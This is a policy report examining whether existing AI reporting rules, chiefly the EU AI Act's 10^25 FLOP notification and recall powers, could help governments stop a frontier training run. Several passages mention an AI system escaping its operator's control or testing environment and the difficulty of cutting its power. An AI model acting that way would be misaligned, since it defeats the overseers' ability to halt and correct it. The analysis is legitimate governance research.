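# Existing AI reporting rules as part of an AI off switch

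## What it takes to stop a frontier training run

An AI off switch is the set of technical, legal and institutional means by which governments could restrict or stop dangerous AI development and deployment. No government has a complete one, but several have adopted or proposed reporting rules for AI developers and for the cloud companies that rent computers to them. The main ones are the European Union's AI Act, the US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, California's frontier AI transparency law and a US proposal to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. A government that wanted to stop a large AI project would need much of the information these rules cover, starting with the fact that the project exists, though none of the rules was written for that purpose.

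How useful the reporting rules would be for stopping a training run depends on how companies build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time.

### Training runs and how to count them

A training run is the computation in which an AI model learns from data. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the run adjusts them repeatedly until the model does better. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes two stages of training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and learns to write code, solve science problems and behave as a helpful assistant. A large run takes weeks or months, and the developer's software regularly saves a copy of the half-trained model, called a checkpoint, so that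 a hardware fault does not erase all the progress. Checkpoints matter for stopping a run because they let the developer resume it later or somewhere else.

Frontier training runs use specialized chips, mostly Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Fast network links join thousands of these chips into a computing cluster, housed in a data center that supplies power and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a facility with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, day and night. Some developers own their data centers, and others rent. A forum commenter on *my picture of the present in ai* put Anthropic's access to TPUs at about one gigawatt for 2026, a hundred times the power of that facility. When a developer rents, at least two companies can end the run, the developer and the company it rents from.

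The unit for the size of a run is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP counts the total work in a run, while FLOP per second measures how fast a chip or cluster can do it, a distinction that Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, draw because rules can use either. For pretraining, engineers usually estimate the total as

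FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, each parameter costs about two operations to make a prediction and four more to work out the correction. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of text comes to 9 × 10^25 FLOP. (In models that use only part of their parameters for each token, only that part counts.) An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on paper and perhaps 40% of that in real training, so a cluster of 100,000 of them would get through 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. A cluster of 10,000 would need most of a year.

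Training compute appeals to regulators in large part because it is predictable. The developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data, so it knows roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, even though nobody knows yet what the finished model will be able to do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a fixed value of a measured quantity gets more scrutiny. Its examples are the 10^25 FLOP of the EU's AI Act and the 10^26 of Executive Order 14110. A compute threshold also does not affect most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimated that only a few companies could carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year, and pointed out that a threshold can trigger an audit before the run begins.

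The compute threshold is still only a proxy for danger, and it becomes outdated. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10^26 FLOP, and adds that this figure includes the second stage of training. Some of those models advanced the frontier. The threshold also covers only training. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the existing threshold rules, found that none of them imposes any duty on inference, the computation used to run a trained model.

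### The off switch and its neighbors

The term "off switch" in this sense comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) define it as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure required to shut down sufficiently dangerous AI projects worldwide, "if and when it is deemed necessary". They imagine a legitimate authority controlling it, such as the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. They also say the switch could have different levels, and that a minimum version could work only inside the United States.

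A halt is the use of that capacity to stop defined AI activities. Barnett and Scher use the word for a worldwide moratorium that might last decades, but the distinction between having the capacity and using it also applies to a single training run. MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of the work separates the two because people who disagree about whether a halt is needed might still agree that humanity should be able to carry one out. MIRI's Malo Bourgon made much the same point to a Canadian parliamentary committee, saying that building an off switch "doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development", according to the testimony on openparliament.ca.

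MIRI's governance team expects superhuman AI to lead to human extinction by default, and it advocates a halt as well as the off switch. Barnett and Scher say they assume a halt is politically and technically feasible, and they concede that somebody could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends. The definition can still be useful to readers who reject their forecast, because it sets out what a government would need whatever its reason for stopping.

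A developer can easily end its own training run at any time, without a law requiring it. But an off switch has to work even when the developer does not want to stop. A company decides whether to use its own shutdown command, can reverse that decision the next day, and can stop only its own machines.

The "kill switch" in recent political debate is another kind of mechanism. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, use the term for a way to rapidly interrupt an AI system already involved in a harmful incident. This can range from blocking one network address to disconnecting a whole data center, and must be done by whoever has technical control at that level, who may not be the developer. In September 2026 California's governor told state agencies to draft rules that include a company kill switch, an idea from a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom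 orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objected that such proposals leave it dangerously unclear who acts, what gets shut off and when. Even a perfect kill switch would stop only the one misbehaving system, and not the next model, which may be in training in another building and has not harmed anyone yet.

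### Six functions of a halt

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), also by MIRI's team, describes 35 measures in six groups: locating chips, controlling chip manufacturing, monitoring the use of computing power, monitoring developers by other means, limiting the spread of models and know-how, and overseeing research. It rates 15 of them high in technological readiness, meaning they face no technical hurdle. These include mandatory reporting of capabilities and inspections of data centers. Eight rate low, meaning they don't yet have a working prototype, and several of these are controls built into the chips themselves. Most of the plans for a halt that the paper examines rely on at least some low-rated measures.

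A list of technologies is hard to compare with a law. Koopmanschap and Barten offer a shorter scheme built around three problems: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, keeping new chips from going to unmonitored places, and finding hidden chips. But their scheme assumes an agreement is already in operation, and it doesn't cover legal obstacles or what happens after someone detects a violation. The six functions below are this report's own grouping of the MIRI measures by what an authority has to accomplish, with the legal step added.

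1. Knowing of a run in advance. Compute thresholds, mandatory reporting, whistleblower channels and espionage all serve this purpose. Timing decides how much the knowledge is worth. If a run takes 29 days and the news of it comes on day 30, there is no run left to stop, only a finished model.

2. Locating the hardware and the responsible people. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Epoch's separate catalog of data centers covered facilities with only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. Knowing the owner is a good start, but an official also needs the building and the name of someone inside the company who can end the job.

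3. Having legal authority to order a stop. This is the function that a technical list cannot supply. Barnett and Scher leave it as an open research question whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow, and under which powers. The evidence from a narrower case is discouraging. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, asked whether US authorities could cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so swiftly within the law. If the companies refused to act, the realistic route would run through the courts. The British government has turned down a power of this sort altogether: Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, reports the Cabinet Office's view that the country "cannot simply turn AI off".

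4. Carrying the stop out. With a willing developer this is trivial. With an unwilling one, the authority needs the cloud company, the data center's operator or the electricity supplier to act. Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly simple, technically, to shut down AI systems that remain inside data centers. The grid is a poor lever, though. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. An order to the operator of the building would be worth more than an order to the utility.

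5. Verifying the stop. Verification means checking by something other than the developer's word. The proposed methods include inspectors on site, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning a declared computation to see whether the results match. A dark building is the easy case. It is much harder to confirm that one training run has ended while the same cluster goes on serving customers, because the chips look equally busy either way. Current law does not come close to this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the threshold rules it compared all rely on figures reported by the developers themselves, with no independent technical check.

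6. Keeping the activity from resuming or moving elsewhere. Three of MIRI's six groups, with 15 measures between them, mainly serve this function: control of chip manufacturing, security for model weights and know-how, and limits on research. A checkpoint copied to another country can undo everything that came before. This was in essence the British government's argument. As Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) relays from the BBC, ministers thought that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it stayed available, or if someone developed it, abroad. Hidden clusters are a further problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites and other methods would find most facilities of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody tried to conceal them. Against deliberate concealment, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

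The sixth function probably gets harder with time. As training methods improve, a dangerous run needs fewer chips and fits in a smaller building, which is harder to tell apart from other buildings. The first three functions depend much less on technology. They require paperwork, staff and statutes, which reporting rules could plausibly provide.

### Notification, disclosure, licensing and prohibition

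Rules about AI development come in four kinds. A notification duty requires a developer to tell an authority that a model or training run meets a threshold. A disclosure duty requires a company to publish or hand over other information, such as its safety plans, details of accidents or the identities of its customers. A licensing requirement forbids a developer to begin until an authority agrees, and a prohibition bans the activity altogether.

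When the goal is to halt a run, the important difference between notification and licensing is what happens if the authority does nothing. Under a notification duty, the run goes ahead unless an official finds a separate legal power to stop it and uses it before the run ends, so delay favors the developer. Under licensing, the run cannot lawfully start until the authority approves it. Licensing also holds up harmless projects, and the state needs people able to judge applications.

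The same compute threshold can trigger very different rules. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, would require a license above 10^25 FLOP and forbid runs above 10^27. A draft treaty by MIRI's Aaron Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at 10^22 and forbid runs above 10^24. Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid runs above 10^25, the threshold at which the EU asks for a notification.

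None of the four existing sets of rules requires a developer to get permission before a training run. They mainly require notification and disclosure, although the EU law and the US cloud proposal also contain powers to restrict. Two of the four are in force.

| Rules | Legal status, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable general-purpose models | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110, reporting of training runs and clusters | Revoked |
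| California's frontier AI transparency law | In force |
| US customer identification rule for cloud companies | Proposed, never finalized |

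## The EU duty to notify models above 10^25 FLOP

Articles 51 and 52 of the EU's AI Act require AI developers to notify the European Commission about their largest models, and the duty can arise before training begins. It applies to a model's "provider", meaning the company or other body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that ignore it.

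### From the threshold to the notice

This part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a rough test, which a model meets if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

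Article 51 covers a much smaller class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent to such a model. Because nobody can test the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

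Article 52 attaches a deadline to this presumption. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official online text, requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". That last clause matters most for stopping a run, because without it a developer could finish training, add up the compute and report a completed model. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the relevant part of the preamble, gives the legislators' reasoning that developers allocate compute in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. The stated purpose is to let the AI Office anticipate the model's arrival on the market, and the recital does not mention interrupting training.

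Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider should estimate the model's total compute before starting the large pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it doesn't, the provider should keep tracking its actual and expected compute use, and notify the Commission if the total is later on course to exceed the threshold.

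The notice can be very short. Article 52 requires "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". The Commission reads this as including the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider arrived at it, with any approximations.

When a provider notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk, but it carries the burden of proof. It can cite forecast benchmark scores as evidence, because they bear on whether the model will rank among the most advanced. Safety measures don't help its case, since in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still has risks that somebody must manage. The provider's other duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, those duties end, but the provider must notify again if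 the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model that crossed the threshold without its provider reporting it. It can designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model's capabilities or impact equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. This power depends on the Commission's other sources of information, which have grown recently. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on other firms' models. An employee could use the whistleblower tool during a training run, but companies that build on a model will usually know nothing about it until they can buy access.

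The Act's definition of a general-purpose model weakens the legal case for requiring notice before release. It excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", which fairly describes a model in training, so a reluctant developer could argue that it has nothing to notify yet. The phrase "will be met" and recital 112 suggest otherwise, because early notice would make little sense if the duty began only at release. The guidelines also favor early notice, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) pointed out that the AI Office had promised to clarify how the obligations apply during development, and that the final guidelines contain no significant explanation.

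### What counts toward 10^25

The legal test uses cumulative compute. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and every other step that updates the parameters, as well as the compute used to generate training data, unless those data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. A developer that merges existing models into a new one must include the compute used to create the existing models.

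Providers can leave several large items out of the total. They need not count safety tests and other evaluations, failed experiments, or research that only taught the staff something. They can also exclude auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a main model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one. The distillation exclusion could be important because a distilled model may inherit much of the ability of a parent trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP while its own total stays below the threshold. The parent would need its own notice only if the Act covers it.

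Estimates may be off by 30% either way, provided that the developer honestly believes they fall within that margin and records its assumptions. A developer that expects to use 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore end up using almost 1.3 × 10^25, even though its estimate was acceptable at the time. It would still have to notify once it saw that the total would exceed 10^25 FLOP. The tolerance hardly matters for the largest runs, since a run at five times the threshold stays well above it after a 30% error.

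The duty is also limited because it applies to each model rather than each training run. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run and includes everything the same provider later does to that model, before and after release. This helps a regulator because the provider's safety duties apply throughout development. But a provider that has notified a model can apparently put it through another very large round of reinforcement learning without sending a new notice, and a halt would have to cover such runs.

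### A planned run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that it means to sell in Europe. It reserves 50,000 H100 chips and expects to get 40% of their peak speed. One of the two estimation methods in the guidelines multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed and the utilization:

50,000 × 2,500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is about 29 days of training. The developer could instead use the other method, which multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 21 trillion tokens, this gives the same figure.

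The duty arises when the developer has this estimate, or at the latest when it can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to cross the threshold. A company that reserves its chips half a year ahead should notify half a year ahead. But if it settles the plan on 1 March and starts training on 2 March, the notice is due by 15 March, when the run is nearly half done. With twice as many chips, the run would have about a day left by then. "Without delay" should rule out deliberate waiting, though there could easily be a long argument about when a plan became firm enough to count as knowledge. The developer does not have to wait for a reply at any point.

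Once the notice arrives, this is what it gives the Commission:

| Information | In the notice? |
|---|---|
| Name of the developer | Yes |
| Estimated compute | Yes: 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Method of estimation | Yes |
| Number of chips and length of the run | Perhaps, if the developer used the hardware method |
| Start date and schedule | Not required |
| Location and owner of the data center | Not required |
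| Person who can end the job | Not required |

The fourth row depends on how the developer chooses to estimate training compute. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives information about the model but not the machines. Even the hardware method requires the length of the training run, such as 29 days, but not its dates.

Some providers will give more than this. The Commission strongly advises any provider that contests its classification to describe the model's architecture, size and training data. Others have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can use to show compliance with the Act. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the code's requirement that signatories describe, at a high level, how they intend to develop a model further over the next six months. That is the closest thing to a schedule in the EU system, but it doesn't include an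 address. The AI Office also encourages informal contact during training. In March 2026, before the Office had any power to compel providers to share information, one of its officials said that larger providers had been hesitant to do so, according to *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

A foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU, but under the European Commission's guidelines it has until the model goes on the market to do so. So during the training run, there may be no representative to receive an urgent letter from an official.

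### Models the duty may miss

The developer in the example intended to sell in Europe. Take away that intention and the duty becomes much less certain.

Companies routinely use models in-house before releasing them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. The Commission interprets the Act as requiring the early notice if the company plans an EU release from the start, however long it keeps the model in-house. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers a model that the company never means to release, such as one built to automate its own AI research.

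The argument against coverage starts from Article 2, which sets the Act's scope. It covers AI systems when a provider puts them into service, but models only when a provider places them on the market. Recital 97 adds that the duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the Commission's guidelines, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes the code for a commercial chatbot might well count as placed on the market for this reason.

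Pistillo's better argument for coverage relies on the difference between a model and a system. To do useful work, a model needs connections to tools, data and computers, which make it part of an AI system. If the company then puts that system into service for its own use in the EU, recital 97 treats the model inside it as placed on the market. Models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research are exempt. Pistillo thinks this exception is narrow and borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law to define its limits. Training a small model to study how deception arises would be science, while work on making the company's training more efficient would be product development, which the Act still covers.

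Even if Pistillo is right, the duty is of limited use for stopping a training run. Research and development before internal deployment arguably remains outside the Act, so the developer might not have to notify until its staff start using the finished model. Pistillo's argument is also weak when the model has little connection to Europe, as when a Californian company lets only its Californian staff use the system and its output. A developer that wanted to keep a research model to itself would therefore have a reasonable legal case for not notifying.

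Staying out of the EU market is a simpler way to avoid the duty. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer can clearly state that its model may not be distributed or used in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, that company becomes the provider, but it can hardly give advance notice of a training run that has already finished. The duty depends on where the model is offered or used, regardless of where it is trained. It therefore covers a run in Texas for a model with European customers, but probably not a run in a Finnish data center for a model that nobody will offer or use in the EU, even though a European government could physically reach that data center.

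Outsiders have trouble telling which models are available in the EU. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by the German outlet heise that the Commission declined in September 2026 to say which model versions are available there. The question came up after a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents.

The rule works better for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Providers of smaller open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, but the exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk, so a developer that plans to release a model above 10^25 FLOP must notify like any other. Uploading the model to a public site for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market. The legislators singled out this case in recital 112 because compliance measures are harder to apply after release. Early notice matters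 most for these models because an order to the developer can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is too, and the company must notify. For the 5 × 10^25 FLOP model in the example, the cutoff is about 1.7 × 10^25. A company could therefore retrain it with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the threshold for a new model, without meeting the criterion. If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the cutoff drops to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is a fifth of the cutoff in the example.

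The one-third rule is only an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is what matters. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) questions whether compute tracks this well. It reports that institutions have fine-tuned open-weight models with nowhere near a third of the original compute and quickly made a material difference to what the models could do. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would meet its criterion, and called it primarily forward-looking.

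### Notifications so far and the 2026 amendments

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public count of notifications, by model or by provider. The AI Office must have some list of its own, because when it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, providers with systemic-risk models received additional questions, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Any count would also be incomplete for now, since providers have until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance.

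The available estimates suggest rapid growth in the number of models reaching the threshold. In December 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) reported that a handful of companies were developing systemic-risk models, and that a training run at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that, by April 2026, tens of models were on course to cross the threshold within months.

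The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026, in a package known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not change the notification duty. The European Commission's text of Article 52, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, shows no amendments. In the best-known change, which concerns a different part of the law, Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the main deadline for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, as Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, judged the package more cosmetic than real and thought it mainly gave the EU more time.

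The Commission could change the threshold without another amendment, because Article 51 lets it adjust the figure by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. In recital 111, reprinted in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, the legislators called for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve. By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, Bertuzzi found. Raising the threshold would spare the AI Office many notices about models that are no longer near the frontier, but it would also let some very large runs go unreported. A tenfold increase, to 10^26 FLOP, would remove the automatic duty to report the run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the example.

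## The EU power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

The European Commission receives notices about the largest AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to demand information from a provider, test a model, request safety measures, require the provider to take the model off the EU market, and fine a provider that refuses. These powers apply to a model as a product, so it is doubtful that any of them could stop a training run.

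The European Commission publishes the current text of the AI Act's four relevant articles online as *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*. Much of the procedure is in a separate law, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the summer's amendments to the Act postponed other duties but did not change these powers.

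### Demanding information and testing the model

Article 91 gives the Commission the mildest of the powers, which it can use without any preliminary step. The Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that the Act already requires the provider to keep, or for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

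A request of this kind could fill some of the gaps in the notice. The Act obliges providers of systemic-risk models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, so the Commission could reasonably ask where the hardware is and who runs it. Its case would be weaker if it wanted the location only to prepare for a halt, because the information has to help assess compliance.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. The Office must first consult the AI Board, a body of representatives of the member states. It can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the answers to its information requests were insufficient. To investigate systemic risks at EU level, it can evaluate a model without requesting information first, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The panel adopts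 such alerts by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. According to the EU AI Act Newsletter, enforcement can also start when national market surveillance authorities ask the Commission to act or when companies that build on a model complain about its provider.

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may require access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, as well as the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while testers interact with it. It may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and it can require the provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity. Someone with an employee's access could probably see whether a training job was still running, which is about as close as EU law comes to verification. But the access must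 suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the regulation mentions the infrastructure that hosts a model but not the clusters that train it.

### Changing a model, removing it, and fining the provider

Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measures "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright policy and the appointment of an EU representative
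- measures to mitigate a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The compliance item on the list leaves out Article 52, on notification, and Article 55, on managing systemic risk. A developer that never notified the Commission of its model could be fined, but apparently could not receive a compliance request under this item. Surprisingly, the text requires an evaluation before mitigation but not before a recall, which is the most drastic measure. In practice the Commission would still have to show that a recall was proportionate, which would be difficult if nobody had tested the model.

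Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to mitigate a risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

The implementing regulation adds an emergency power to order interim measures, including a ban on making a model available, before the Commission opens formal proceedings. The Commission can use this power where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and it needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. This is the Commission's fastest power, but others may be easier to defend in court. The regulation rests on two clauses of the Act that allow the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for fines. A provider could argue that a regulation about procedure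 cannot create a new power to ban a product.

The Commission enforces these powers through fines. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant rules, fails to answer a request for information, denies access to a model or ignores a requested measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could pay up to 600 million, and the 15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below 500 million. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which are daily charges that build up until a company obeys, but it sets no rate for them and does not expressly empower the Commission to impose them. Daily charges would be more useful than a single fine for enforcing a halt, since a company in a race might treat a single fine as part of the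 cost of the run.

All the measures are addressed to the provider. The four articles do not let the Commission instruct a cloud company or data center operator to cut the provider off.

### Delay and appeal

The law fixes only a few of the waiting periods:

| Power | Minimum wait in law | What else takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | None | The provider's deadline for answering |
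| Evaluation | None | Consulting the AI Board, getting access, testing |
| Mitigation | Ten working days, unless urgent | The evaluation that must come first |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Ten working days, unless urgent | Gathering enough evidence to defend the measure |
| Interim measure | None | Finding a prima facie infringement |
| Fine | 21 days | The investigation and access to the file |

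The ten working days come from the EU's general law on market surveillance. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reprints the recital that extends the procedural rights in Article 18 of that law to model providers. Those rights include a chance to comment before an authority acts. The 21 days are the minimum a provider gets to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before a fine. The answer can run to 50 pages, not counting annexes, and the provider can ask for more time.

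Suppose the Commission starts work on the first day of the 29-day run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and moves fast. It gives the provider a week to open up access, tests the half-trained model for two weeks and allows ten working days for comments. It then requests mitigation on about day 35, six days after the run has finished. If it claims urgency and skips the comments, it makes the request on day 21. If the provider ignores the request, the Commission has to send preliminary findings and wait another three weeks before it can impose a fine.

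Fine proceedings can take much longer. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information or access restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years. The prospect of a fine may deter a company that expects to be in business in ten years, but it does not stop a run that ends next month.

A provider can also go to court. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the EU's Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act. The Court has unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. Under the EU's general rules, a company has two months to bring a case. Filing one does not suspend the decision unless a judge orders it, so an appeal would not automatically put a withdrawn model back on sale.

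### Leaving the market and stopping the training

An order that removes a model from the EU market is not an order to stop training it. Article 93 speaks of restricting the "making available on the market", which the Act defines as supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, as Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* sets out. A restriction might limit the supply to certain customers or functions. Withdrawal means keeping a product from being supplied any further, and recall means getting it back from customers or disabling it. (The Act defines the last two only for AI systems, so applying them to a model takes some interpretation.)

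A withdrawal order during the run would have no effect on the developer in the example, because its model isn't on the market yet. At most, the Commission could bar a future European launch. The developer could still finish the run, sell the model in America and Asia, and use it in-house to write code for its successor.

An order issued after the model's release would work as intended in Europe. European customers would lose access, and any harm the model was causing through its European users should mostly end. But the developer would still have the weights on its servers and could continue to train the model, including on the chips that had been serving Europeans.

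A withdrawal also applies to one named model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the strongest tools in the Act, but he warned that providers can say they have shut a model down and are using another one. He thinks the more important question is what powers can prevent the next incident (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

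The power gives the Commission leverage. A company that stands to lose its European revenue has a reason to negotiate, and it might agree to pause training as part of a deal. That reason is stronger if more of its business is in Europe, and weaker if it expects the model in training to be worth more than that business.

### Could "mitigation" reach a run in progress?

The Commission's best legal basis for intervening in a training run in progress is the second item in Article 93, mitigation measures. Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission told Soares that this duty covers a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", and that the risks include a loss of control over the model. If a provider must mitigate risks during training, the authority enforcing that duty should be able to request mitigation during training too.

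The wording of Article 93 supports this argument. The third item expressly refers to the market, but the second, on mitigation, does not, which suggests that mitigation can include changes to a company's internal activities. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers reasonably foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, so the Commission would not have to wait for an accident. Testers with access to the weights could evaluate a checkpoint. If it showed that the model was learning to attack computer networks and that the developer could not contain it, suspending the training run might be the only measure that reduced the risk.

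The argument against begins with the Act's exclusion of models still in research and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel described the Act to Soares as product legislation, built on concepts such as placing a product on the market. In his view, experts have not yet agreed how the AI Office may use its powers on a model before it is released.

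The structure of Article 93 also weighs against reading its second item as a power to end a training run. The legislators put the drastic measures in the third item, and all of them concern the market. Ordering a developer to abandon a run that may have cost hundreds of millions of euros is more drastic still, so it would be odd if they had put that power in the milder-sounding second item, and a court would want clearer wording to find it there.

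The Commission has not claimed such a power. Bot Mutiny quotes an anonymous official who told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official made one exception, for a model that escapes its testing environment and then affects the EU market. Scannell thought even this exception was a stretch. The statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that duties begin with pretraining, unless the Commission believes it can enforce those duties only later. Either way, if the Commission ordered a halt during training, it would have to explain why the press had been told it would not enforce during testing.

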